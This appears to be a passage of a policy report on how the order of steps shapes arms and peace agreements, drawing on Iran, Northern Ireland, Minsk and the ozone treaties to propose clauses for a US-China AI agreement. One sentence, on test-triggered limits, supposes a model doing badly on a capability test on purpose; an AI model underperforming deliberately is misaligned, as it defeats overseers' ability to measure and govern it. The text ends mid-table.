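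The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 provided for a shared government and set a target of two years for disarmament. The parties promised only to use any influence they had with the armed groups, and the dispute over order started again. Many unionists refused to govern with Sinn Féin before the IRA disarmed, while Sinn Féin pointed out that the agreement contained no such condition. In July 1999 the independent commission, led by the Canadian general John de Chastelain, reported only one act of disarmament, by a small unionist group, according to The Irish Times' *De Chastelain's report on decommissioning* (1999). The IRA had not named anyone to speak to the commission. In a report that December, kept by the archive CAIN (1999), the commission repeated that disarmament "cannot be imposed", although it was prepared to set a period in which it should start.

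Unionists took the risk of entering the shared government in December 1999. Ten weeks later the IRA still had not begun disarming, and the British government suspended the new institutions. They resumed in May 2000 after the IRA offered to let two foreign statesmen repeatedly inspect some of its weapons dumps. The inspectors could check that nobody had removed the weapons, but the IRA still had them. It destroyed a first batch in October 2001. The institutions collapsed again a year later, but in September 2005 the commission announced that the IRA had finished disarming, more than five years late. Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party had demanded photographs, which the IRA refused as humiliating, so two clergymen watched instead. Unionists and Sinn Féin returned to government together in 2007.

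Supporters of the process attribute its success to patience and the commission's independence. Others point to outside pressure. In August 2001 Colombia arrested three Irish republicans on suspicion of training guerrillas, and the September 11 attacks soon made American supporters less tolerant of armed groups. A bank robbery and a murder blamed on the IRA had a similar effect in 2004 and 2005. Sinn Féin was also winning elections, so the weapons had become less useful to republicans than the seats they put at risk. These explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that the commission made disarmament easier to carry out once republican leaders wanted it.

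### Elections before the border

In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed uprising in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. In February 2015 negotiators in Minsk produced a package of measures, which Russia's ambassador sent to the UN in *Letter dated 12 February 2015 from the Permanent Representative* (Churkin, 2015). The package set the order of its military steps. Both armies would withdraw heavy weapons by equal distances, starting within two days of a ceasefire and finishing within fourteen, and monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) would check the withdrawal.

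The political steps favoured one side. Ukraine would start to regain control of its border with Russia the day after local elections in the areas outside its control. It would regain full control only after a constitutional reform that took account of those areas, on terms agreed with their representatives. The package also required foreign forces to leave, but it set no date and did not name Russia's troops.

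*The Minsk Conundrum* sets out the order Ukraine wanted: a ceasefire, a Russian withdrawal, the return of border control and then elections. Ukrainians argued that nobody could vote freely with Russian forces nearby and the border open. Russia insisted on elections and autonomy first. President Putin said in 2019 that handing over the border too early would expose local people to a massacre.

Frank-Walter Steinmeier, then Germany's foreign minister, suggested granting the autonomy in two steps. A law on special status would take effect provisionally on the evening of the elections and become permanent if the OSCE found them free and fair. Like Iran's Implementation Day, the formula made an outside report the trigger. But it did not settle who would control the border or whose troops would be in the area on polling day. Ukraine accepted the formula in writing in October 2019, and large protests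 followed. President Zelensky said there would be no elections until Ukraine controlled the border. Leaders discussed the formula again in Paris that December, but the elections never took place. In February 2022 Russia recognised the two breakaway areas as states and invaded the rest of Ukraine.

A blog post called *The Minsk Protocols* lists the order of steps as one of the Minsk agreements' most critical flaws. Allan (2020), in *The Minsk Conundrum*, a Chatham House paper, attributes the agreements' failure to a disagreement that no order could have resolved, because Ukraine considered itself sovereign and Russia wanted to limit its sovereignty. Queen Mary University of London's *Ukraine deal* faults the Western mediators for seeking a compromise between these positions. Russian officials blame Ukraine for never granting the autonomy it had promised, and cite Angela Merkel's later remark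 that the agreements gave Ukraine time to grow stronger.

Allan's explanation is the most persuasive. If Ukraine had regained the border first, Russia would have lost its means of forcing through the autonomy it wanted. If the elections and autonomy had come first, Ukraine might have given Russia's allies a lasting hold on Ukrainian policy before learning whether Russia would leave. Each side's preferred order would have given it most of what it wanted even if the process had stopped halfway.

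### Four comparisons

| | Could the parties divide the steps? | Could they reverse them? | Who certified them? | Did they agree on the final outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Fuel and disablement, yes; the reactor and sampling, hardly | Mostly, within months | The six governments, with the IAEA in a supporting role | Unclear |
| Iran | Yes | Sanctions relief quickly, nuclear steps more slowly | The IAEA | For the term of the deal, until 2018 |
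| Northern Ireland | Yes, though the first weapon mattered most | Shared government, yes; destroyed weapons, no | An independent commission | Largely, from 1998 |
| Ukraine | Weapons withdrawals, yes; autonomy and the border, only in part | Autonomy, with difficulty | The OSCE, for the ceasefire and the elections | No |

The first exchanges worked best where the parties could divide what each side owed into small parts. Neither side would gain much by cheating on a trade of a ton of oil for a few fuel rods, or half a billion dollars for some diluted uranium. But a physically small step could still have large political consequences. The IRA could have destroyed a single rifle with almost no military loss, but it refused for years because doing so would have looked like surrender. A North Korean soil sample would have weighed only a few grams, but it might have discredited the country's whole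 nuclear declaration.

Reversible steps had mixed effects. North Korea agreed quickly to disable its nuclear facilities because it could reverse the step, but this also meant that the step gave the Americans limited reassurance. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* warned that the plant for extracting plutonium would take only months to restart. In Northern Ireland, the British government could suspend the shared government, which made it safer for unionists to enter before the IRA had disarmed. In Iran's case, an American president could undo sanctions relief with a signature, while Iran would have to rebuild what it had dismantled. That imbalance explains much of Iran's later demand for guarantees.

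Certification made a large difference when the parties had agreed in advance on what the certifier would look for and what would follow from its report. The IAEA had such a list in Iran. De Chastelain's commission had a legal mandate and compared the weapons it saw with official estimates, but it kept the inventory secret and needed the clergymen to make its findings more credible. In North Korea, the United States judged for itself whether the declaration was good enough, and changed its terms as it did so. OSCE monitors in Ukraine could record ceasefire violations, but their reports triggered no steps in the political part of the package. Even good certification could not keep a party in an agreement, and the United States left the Iran deal although the IAEA had found that Iran was complying.

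Agreement on the outcome seems to have mattered most. The 2013 deal with Iran had already accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment, which removed the largest dispute before negotiators wrote the 2015 calendar. In Northern Ireland, most parties had accepted that the territory would stay in the United Kingdom until a majority voted otherwise. The parties to the Minsk package had not agreed on an outcome. Four cases cannot prove the point, and it is easy to infer a hidden disagreement from any failure. Negotiators can look for one beforehand by asking each side to describe the day after the last step, which in Minsk would have produced two conflicting descriptions of Ukraine.

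### Chips in return for transparency

The closest counterpart in AI would be a trade in which the United States sold China the advanced chips it has restricted since 2022, and China let outsiders see how it uses them. The United States would probably want to inspect data centres before it shipped the chips, while China would probably want the chips first.

Parts of the trade of chips for transparency already exist. In 2024 the United States created a scheme that let approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment, in return for regular reports and visits by American officials. Data centres in China were not eligible. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue going to the US government, rather than the transparency an AI agreement would require.

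Chips can be delivered in batches as easily as fuel oil. Suppose A promises B 100,000 chips and delivers them in ten batches, each after inspectors have found the previous batch where B declared it. If B hid the first batch, A would stop the deliveries. B would gain little because 10,000 chips would still need more than nine months for the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier examples, and they would add less than 1% to China's existing stock of frontier chips. Small batches make the exchange safe, but they are also a weak reward unless the later ones are much larger.

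A bigger problem is that A cannot take back chips it has delivered and B cannot take back what inspectors have learned. A could instead rent B computing power in data centres outside China, which A could cut off in minutes, but B would then depend on A's goodwill, as Iran depended on the outcome of the next American election. Building location checks or an off switch into the chips would also give A more control. However, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in a chip it sold there, so B might see such features as a threat.

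Certifying the first steps would be fairly simple. A neutral team, which nobody has yet appointed, could match serial numbers with delivery records, much as the IAEA counted centrifuges, and its report could automatically release the next batch. Certifying what the chips computed would be much harder, and A might then ask for the more intrusive checks earlier than B thought it had promised them, as the United States did in 2008. The two would need to write down from the start which deliveries depended on counting and which on deeper access.

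The comparison with North Korea is weakest on the effect of the reward. Fuel oil kept North Korean power stations running and did little for its nuclear weapons program. Chips would help B train the systems the agreement was meant to control, so they are more like the reactor, which the Americans did not want to discuss until the end. The two governments may also want different outcomes. American officials have defended the export controls as a way to stay ahead, while China wants to catch up and stop depending on American chips. A trade of a few batches of chips for a few site visits could survive that disagreement, as the exchange of oil for disablement did for more than a year. A trade large enough to change which country leads probably could not, unless the two had first agreed on how large a gap both could accept.

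## Treaty clauses that get round a dispute over order

Treaty clauses can deal with many smaller disputes about order, though they cannot give two governments the same aims. A clause can require two acts to happen on the same day, set a number for eighteen months while the parties argue about the permanent one, or start a duty only when a named event occurs. Governments used several such clauses to protect the ozone layer and tightened their limits twice in the first five years.

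### How the ozone treaties tightened

In the early 1980s governments disagreed about how to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Each side proposed a measure that would have required more of the other side than of itself. The United States, Canada and some Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, as several of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left its factories room to increase output.

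Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985 without agreeing on a limit for CFCs, but they arranged to negotiate one. The text, in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), requires "appropriate measures" but sets no limit on any chemical. It commits the parties to research and sharing data, and creates a conference that can adopt protocols, which are further treaties with specific rules. In the closing document of the signing conference, UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), delegates acknowledged that experts had failed to finish a protocol on CFCs. They asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to reconvene the experts, called for a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and authorised another conference to adopt the protocol "if possible in 1987".

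Negotiators met their deadline for the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The text, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. It relied on countries to report their own production and trade, with no inspectors, and left them to agree on how to handle violations at their first meeting. The protocol weights each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, but the weight for one of the eight listed chemicals was still "to be determined".

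The parties can tighten the schedule without asking every legislature to ratify the change. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. A proposed change, called an adjustment, has to circulate for six months before a meeting. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN formally notifies them.

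UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) replaced the voting rule's consumption test with two majorities, one among developing countries and one among the rest, so neither group could impose an adjustment on the other. The parties have in practice relied on consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably made it harder for one country to hold out.

The adjustments sped up the schedule considerably. The figures show the consumption of the original CFCs that developed countries could still have, as a share of the 1986 level:

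| Schedule | 1995 | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original protocol, 1987 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| London adjustments, 1990 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| Copenhagen adjustments, 1992 | 25% | 0 | 0 |

The second row comes from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), which dates the adjustments to 29 June 1990 and their entry into force to 7 March 1991. The third comes from UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992).

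However, the parties add new chemicals by amendment, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) records that the amendment, which covers a group of climate-warming refrigerants, dates from October 2016 and took effect in January 2019. China joined it only in 2021 and the United States in 2022.

An AI agreement could divide its rules in the same way. In invented wording, the clause on adjustments might read:

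> The Conference may lower the limit in Annex 1 by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group of parties. The new limit binds all parties after sixty days.

A and B could then sign before they agreed on how fast to tighten the limit, though drafters would have to put everything they expect to change into the adjustable part. If the annex counted only training computation and developers shifted more computation to running their models, the parties would need an amendment to include it. They could avoid this by listing both kinds from the start and giving computation for running models a weight of zero, much as the ozone negotiators listed a chemical before they had determined its ozone-depleting potential.

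The voting rule is harder to copy. On the figures used earlier, China has about 5% of the world's frontier chips, and the United States probably has more than half. If changes needed the support of countries holding half the chips, the United States could block any change and China could block none. Requiring separate majorities would be fairer, but if A and B each dominated a group, each would have a veto. Ozone diplomats could accept being outvoted because a bad result would cost some of their industries money, but A and B might think a bad result would endanger their security.

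Circumstances also helped the ozone negotiators. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits in 1986. Once governments had the will to act, the adjustment clause let them do so within months. Reporting without inspectors was tolerable because scientists can detect CFCs by measuring the air, a method that cannot detect secret AI training runs. Even so, scientists did not report until 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

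### Exchanging at the same moment

When neither side will go first, both can give what they owe to a third party that releases everything together. In January 1981, Iran was holding 52 American hostages and the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets. The United States moved almost $8 billion into an escrow account at the Bank of England, from which neither government could withdraw it at will. When Algeria, the mediator, certified that the hostages had left Iran, the bank released the money.

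Lists of chips would suit this method better than most things in an AI agreement:

> Each party shall deposit an encrypted inventory of its AI chips by 1 March. The depositary shall release both inventories on the same day, after it has received both keys.

Simultaneous exchange through a depositary removes the risk that A discloses its chips and B then discloses nothing. But B could still deposit a false list and receive a true one, since the depositary cannot read either list. The method also helps little with acts that take time to check. A and B could halt their largest training runs at the same hour, but each would find out only later whether the other had stopped. Simultaneous exchange therefore works best for things that someone can count when they are delivered, such as money, chips and signatures.

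A package deal extends the idea to a whole negotiation. If A will not discuss limits before inspections and B wants the reverse, they can negotiate both in parallel on the understanding that neither is final until everything is. The treaty might say:

> The limits in Part I, the inspection rules in Part II and the charter in Part III form one agreement. No party may ratify one Part without the others.

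In a package deal, each side can make a concession in one part without fear that the other will accept it and give nothing in return elsewhere. But a single unsettled issue delays everything. Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a package from 1973 to 1982, and the United States then refused to sign because it objected to the chapter on seabed mining. The convention took effect in 1994, after governments had agreed to change that chapter. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a compute limit chosen at the start of a nine-year negotiation would be out of date by a factor of nearly 20,000 at the end. An AI package should therefore be small, perhaps with one reporting threshold, one method of checking it and one joint commission.

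### Freezes and placeholder numbers

A freeze with an expiry date lets governments restrain themselves while they still disagree about permanent terms. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union had more launchers, which the United States would hardly have accepted permanently but could accept for a while, partly because it was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The freeze did not limit warheads, and both sides added thousands. A freeze on training runs would similarly encourage developers to spend their effort on whatever it left out, such as better algorithms or longer use of existing models.

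The expiry date reassures a government that it is not giving up its position for good, and puts pressure on both to finish the talks. But the restraint can also expire with nothing to replace it. New START, the last treaty limiting the largest nuclear arsenals, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly president said there are now no binding limits on strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that diplomats at another conference in May dropped a call for talks on a successor treaty from their draft, and then failed to adopt the draft.

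Short freezes also multiply the occasions on which something can go wrong. The three-month AI deal discussed earlier would need seven renewals before a secure processor was ready. If each renewal had a 90% chance, the deal would have a 48% chance of surviving all seven. A longer first term would help, as would a short automatic extension while talks continue:

> For twelve months, no party shall begin a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The freeze continues for a further six months unless a party gives sixty days' notice to end it.

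Placeholder thresholds apply the same idea to a single number. Diplomats similarly put unsettled words in square brackets when drafting. In UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a draft for the Copenhagen meeting, only the figure is in brackets in the sentence on the 1994 cut, as "[twenty five] per cent". Unlike bracketed text, a placeholder has legal force until a set date, when it lapses unless the parties confirm it.

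When a treaty sets a provisional limit for the parties to confirm later, the important choice is what happens if they don't confirm it. Suppose party A wants a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, party B wants 10²⁴, and they agree on 10²⁵ for eighteen months. If the limit then disappears, A can get its way by refusing to confirm anything. If it falls to 10²⁴, B can do the same. When both must agree to a change, the side that prefers the default has the stronger position, so the parties may end up arguing over the default instead of the number.

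The best default may be one that both dislike. For example, A and B might also have agreed that A will deliver chips to B in batches:

> The limit of 10²⁵ FLOP applies for eighteen months. If the parties have not confirmed or replaced it by then, it falls to 10²⁴ FLOP and deliveries under Annex 3 stop.

A would lose its larger training runs and B would lose its chips, so both would have a reason to settle. The ozone negotiators chose a firmer default for their 50% cut. It would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise. Countries that doubted the cut could sign knowing they would have another chance to stop it, but they would have to persuade most of the others.

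### Duties that wait for an event

A conditional duty lets governments sign a treaty even if they disagree about whether a danger is close enough to justify a limit. If government A thinks a dangerous capability is ten years away and government B thinks it is two, both can accept a rule that starts when the capability appears, because A doesn't expect the rule to apply soon. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Cass-Beggs and others that would forbid development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. In this proposal the event ends the duty instead of starting it, but governments could still disagree about whether it has happened. Unless the text defines "adequate", each government can apply its own standard, as the United States could have done under the Baruch Plan.

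A test result is more definite, though it depends on the testing software, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Developers might also avoid the trigger by not running the test, or a model might do badly on purpose. Drafters could guard against both by adding a date:

> Each party shall stop training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP thirty days after the Technical Body reports that a model has passed the test in Annex 2, or on 1 January 2029, whichever comes first.

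Even if the annex named the tester, the software and the pass mark, the first model to pass the test would already exist. The test would therefore have to detect the capability early enough for thirty days to make a difference.

Conditions can also link one party's performance to another's. In 1990 developing countries did not want to give up CFCs on a promise that richer countries would pay for substitutes later. The London Amendment created a fund to cover the agreed extra costs and recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. A country that has taken all practicable steps but does not receive enough to comply can notify the treaty's secretariat. The parties consider the case at their next meeting, and until then they cannot use the violations procedure against that country.

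The London rule is a compromise, because it doesn't cancel the duty automatically but also doesn't force the poorer country to perform it unpaid. It would suit AI agreements in which the leading country promises to share later benefits in return for restraint now. *Treaty-Following AI* lists enforcing such promises among the main hurdles for AI agreements. It proposes designing AI agents to refuse instructions that would breach a chosen treaty, so that a government's own systems would carry out its promise. If this worked, A could make sharing automatic. But B would have to verify that A used such agents for the relevant work, which brings back much of the original problem.

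### Starting before ratification

Ratification often takes years, and a legislature may want evidence that an agreement works before voting to ratify it. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main treaty about treaties, allows states to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. They can agree to this in the treaty or separately. Unless they arrange otherwise, a state can stop applying the treaty provisionally by telling the others that it does not intend to join. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

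For AI, the provisions to start early are those that produce evidence and are easy to stop:

> From the date of signature, each party shall provisionally apply Article 4 on declarations and Article 5 on test inspections.

The United States and the Soviet Union took sixteen years to agree on how to verify their 1974 treaty on underground tests. They might have avoided some of that delay if they had provisionally exchanged the geological data that the treaty required.

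Provisional application may be too easy to leave, so that B collects a year of declarations from A and then announces that it will not ratify. It may also bind a government more than its legislature expected. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 and applied it provisionally until 2009 without ratifying it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos for violations during that period, rejecting Russia's objection that the treaty had not bound it in this way. American senators would probably object too if a president used provisional application to start a costly limit before they had voted. Provisional application is safer for a few declarations and trial inspections than for a ban.

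### Taking effect without everyone

Drafters often want a treaty to take effect only when enough states have joined, because no state wants to be bound alone. The test ban treaty's list of 44 named states provides that assurance, but it also lets any one of them block the treaty from taking effect.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, so a single country could have blocked it only if it consumed more than a third. The protocol met this condition and took effect on 1 January 1989. The Chemical Weapons Convention required sixty-five ratifications, with no minimum share. Hungary supplied the sixty-fifth in October 1996, which meant the convention would take effect 180 days later whether or not other countries had joined. The US Senate gave its approval on 24 April 1997,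 five days before the convention took effect. Supporters had warned that if the United States missed the date, it would have no seat on the new organisation's council and no inspectors on its staff.

A waiver is another way to avoid a veto. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, was to take effect only after every country in the region and several outside powers had joined, but each government could waive this condition for itself. Most did, so the treaty applied among them from the late 1960s, although Cuba did not ratify it until 2002.

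An AI agreement might combine these rules:

> This Agreement enters into force ninety days after A, B and any four other states have ratified it. A state may waive the requirement for any other state's ratification.

Under the formula, only A and B keep a veto. On the figures above, a two-thirds rule based on shares of the world's chips would let the agreement start without B but not without A, so it would be less neutral than it might seem. No formula can make an agreement between two rivals useful if one of them stays out. A could use the waiver to go ahead alone, but probably would not.

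### Letting others join later

A treaty that starts with a small group of states does not have to satisfy every government at once. This approach suits disputes where most states would accept a rule, but each is waiting to see who else will or hopes to benefit while the others hold back. The founders therefore have to make staying out unattractive.

The Montreal Protocol did this through trade. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year, and later had to restrict exports to them. A non-member could escape these restrictions by showing that it was obeying the limits. States that joined late immediately had to meet all the limits then in force for the founders, so they gained nothing by waiting. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply, and the 1990 fund gave them another reason to join. China joined in 1991 and India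 in 1992.

For AI, the founders could control the supply of chips, since only a few countries make the most advanced ones and the machines that produce them:

> Parties shall not export AI chips to a state outside this Agreement unless the Technical Body certifies that the state observes Annex 1.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Trager and others, in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that "middle powers", countries with large markets but no leading developers, could admit only AI agents that meet certain standards.

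These incentives work best on countries that need the group's chips or customers, and least on B, which already faces American export controls and is trying to make its own chips. If the founders left B out and then tried to force it to join, they might speed up that effort. A group without B could still set up inspections, train staff and publish its error rates, but its members would be unlikely to accept a burdensome limit while B kept training AI models.

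### Snapback

A state may hesitate to lift restrictions if it would need everyone's consent to bring them back. A snapback clause instead requires consent to keep them lifted. Under the Iranian deal of 2015, if a participant reported serious non-performance to the UN Security Council, the earlier sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a permanent member that made the report could restore the sanctions even if the accused state's allies objected.

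A snapback clause makes the response to a violation much faster, which matters as much as fast detection. In the earlier example, the largest safe step was 40 if A detected cheating after a year and responded at once. It would fall to 25.6 if A then needed two more years to win a vote on restoring restrictions, but only to about 39 with a thirty-day snapback.

An AI version might restore export controls:

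> If a party reports a serious breach, licences for AI chip exports to the accused party end after thirty days unless the Commission votes to keep them.

With only two parties, requiring the Commission to be unanimous would in effect let A end the exports whenever it liked. B would therefore want an independent body to confirm the breach, which would slow the response. A compromise might suspend deliveries after thirty days and restore them if the body rejected the accusation.

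A snapback cannot recover chips that A has already delivered or secrets that B has already learned. It also needs clear rules on who may use it, as the 2025 dispute over the Iranian clause showed. If the only penalty is to restore every restriction at once, a government may ignore small violations rather than destroy the agreement. A graded clause that cut deliveries by a quarter for a late declaration and stopped them for a hidden training run would be more credible.

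### The fissile material treaty

These clauses all postpone or bypass a disagreement, but postponement can fail completely. Since the 1990s, governments have been trying to ban the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. They are working through the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 members and decides by consensus.

States disagreed from the beginning about existing stocks of fissile material. Those with large stocks wanted to ban only future production. Pakistan, which had less than India, feared this would make its disadvantage permanent. In March 1995 the Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, reported a way to start negotiations anyway. The Conference on Disarmament would negotiate a non-discriminatory and effectively verifiable ban on production, and any delegation could raise the question of existing stocks during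 the talks. India and the nuclear powers could read this "Shannon mandate" as covering only future production, while Pakistan could expect to argue for more.

The conference agreed to the mandate, but members then made the talks wait for progress on other subjects, including nuclear disarmament. A negotiating committee met for a few weeks in August 1998. Its authority ended with that year's session, and the members could not agree to renew it. In 2004 the United States reopened the question of verification by saying that a ban could not be effectively verified. In May 2009 the conference adopted a plan of work that included the negotiations, but Pakistan blocked the steps needed to begin. By then India had gained access to imported uranium for its power stations, which could let it use its own uranium for weapons.

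Negotiations have still not begun. In June 2024, the conference set up five subsidiary bodies to cover its whole agenda, but these are forums for discussion (decision reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Its 2026 agenda still opens with ending the nuclear arms race, the item under which members usually discuss fissile material (Conference on Disarmament, 2026). Pakistan's ambassador, then president of the conference, warned against blaming its machinery for the long impasse, because it had negotiated earlier treaties under essentially the same rules (Associated Press of Pakistan, *International security environment deteriorated markedly*, 2026).

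He has a point, since the conference did negotiate most of the test ban treaty. But the rules made the impasse easy to maintain. The committee lapsed each year unless every member agreed to renew it, so a state that preferred no treaty only had to wait. The ozone negotiators had a target date and could vote as a last resort. They were also postponing a question that further research could help them agree on, whereas research could not settle whether Pakistan should accept a permanent disadvantage. The Shannon mandate had left that question to the talks, so Pakistan had good reason to keep them from starting.

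Governments have just postponed another such dispute, this time over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva agreed in November to develop an instrument within two years but left open whether it would be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding one finished by the end of 2026. Unlike the Shannon mandate, the new mandate has a deadline, and it requires experts to make recommendations on the instrument's legal status. But it specifies no outcome if governments disagree again in 2028, so states that oppose a binding treaty can still let the deadline pass.

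An AI mandate that deferred the choice of threshold would run the same risk. If A expects the eventual threshold to preserve its lead and B expects it to remove that lead, both may sign the mandate and then argue for years about whether to begin talks. They could reduce the risk by agreeing on a provisional number, a date and a default beforehand. If they cannot agree even on those, they will learn early that their real dispute is over the threshold.

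### Matching clauses to deadlocks

| Deadlock | Clauses that address it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Each side wants the other to perform first | Simultaneous exchange, with a third party holding what both owe | The 1981 hostage settlement |
| Each side wants a different part settled first | A small package deal | The Law of the Sea convention, as a warning about size |
| The sides accept restraint but not permanent terms | A freeze with an expiry date | The 1972 missile freeze |
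| The right number is unknown or will soon be out of date | A placeholder threshold with an agreed default, or binding adjustments | The Montreal Protocol |
| The sides disagree about when the danger will arrive | A duty that starts on a test result or a fixed date | None close for AI tests |
| One side must act now for a benefit later | A duty linked to the benefit | The London Amendment |
| A legislature wants evidence before it ratifies | Provisional application of declarations and trial inspections | The 1974 test limit, as a missed chance |
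| A less important state holds out | Entry into force by number or share, or a waiver | The Chemical Weapons Convention, Tlatelolco |
| Outsiders wait or hope to profit | A founding group with trade limits and benefits for joining | The Montreal Protocol |
| A state fears that it could not restore restrictions | Snapback | The 2015 Iranian deal |

Treaty clauses cannot resolve four kinds of deadlock. If one country expects to gain more from winning the AI race than from any agreement the other could offer, better wording will not persuade it to sign. If the two want incompatible outcomes, such as a permanent American lead and an end to that lead, a clause can only delay the choice between them. If a check would reveal more than a state can safely show, the parties need a better verification tool or a different rule. And if one secret training run could bring a decisive advantage before anyone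 noticed, any penalty would come too late.

Negotiators can partly test for the first two by asking each government whether it would accept the agreement if a neutral party could guarantee that both sides would perform every step on time. If a government says no, it objects to the bargain itself. Otherwise, its problem is with order or trust, and one of these clauses may help.

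## What governments have agreed on AI so far, and in what order

Governments have made few binding agreements on AI so far, so they have had little use for such clauses. Since 2023 they have founded institutes and a scientific panel and held a series of summits. The United States and China have promised to warn each other of dangerous incidents, but they have not agreed on a compute or capability threshold, or on letting inspectors into their data centres.

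### Summits, institutes and the United Nations

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, stating that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China signed, but the declaration set no limits on these models.

Thresholds came up at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where governments let companies set their own. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds before the following summit, but China did not sign. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined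 to sign its final statement. When governments met again in New Delhi a year later, they talked mostly about the economic benefits of AI.

In November 2023, Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test frontier models, and other countries followed. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, two policy researchers writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, put the American testing centre's annual budget at $15 million and the British institute's at nearly $90 million. They say American developers released 59 notable models last year, compared with one from British developers.

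In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments that was to start in Geneva in July 2026. Neither covers military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman repeated in September that China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Asia Times (2026) reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

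### How the United States and China came to talk

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a meeting in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. The White House account described the talks as a way to improve AI safety, while the Chinese account only listed AI alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks on AI. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in writing, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. It is still the clearest rule on AI that the two have jointly accepted, but it has no way to check compliance. The official AI talks then lapsed for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

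Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described a "protocol" whose main purpose would be to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. Such a protocol would have been a convenient place to start, because neither government would have had to restrain itself.

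The American proposal had changed by September. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not anything like a treaty. The American trade representative said that chip export controls were not part of the talks, although China had consistently wanted to reopen that issue.

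Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington later that week. According to China's commerce ministry, Bessent and He lead the dialogue within the existing trade talks and had already held a first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The dialogue therefore has two senior leaders who meet regularly, but it also ties AI safety to the trade relationship. If the tariff truce collapses, which is due to expire in January 2027, that could interrupt the AI dialogue as well as the trade talks.

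### Two texts for one agreement

The White House and the Chinese government each published their own account of the September agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the sentences on the dialogue and the channel are nearly identical. The differences are in what surrounds them:

| | United States | China |
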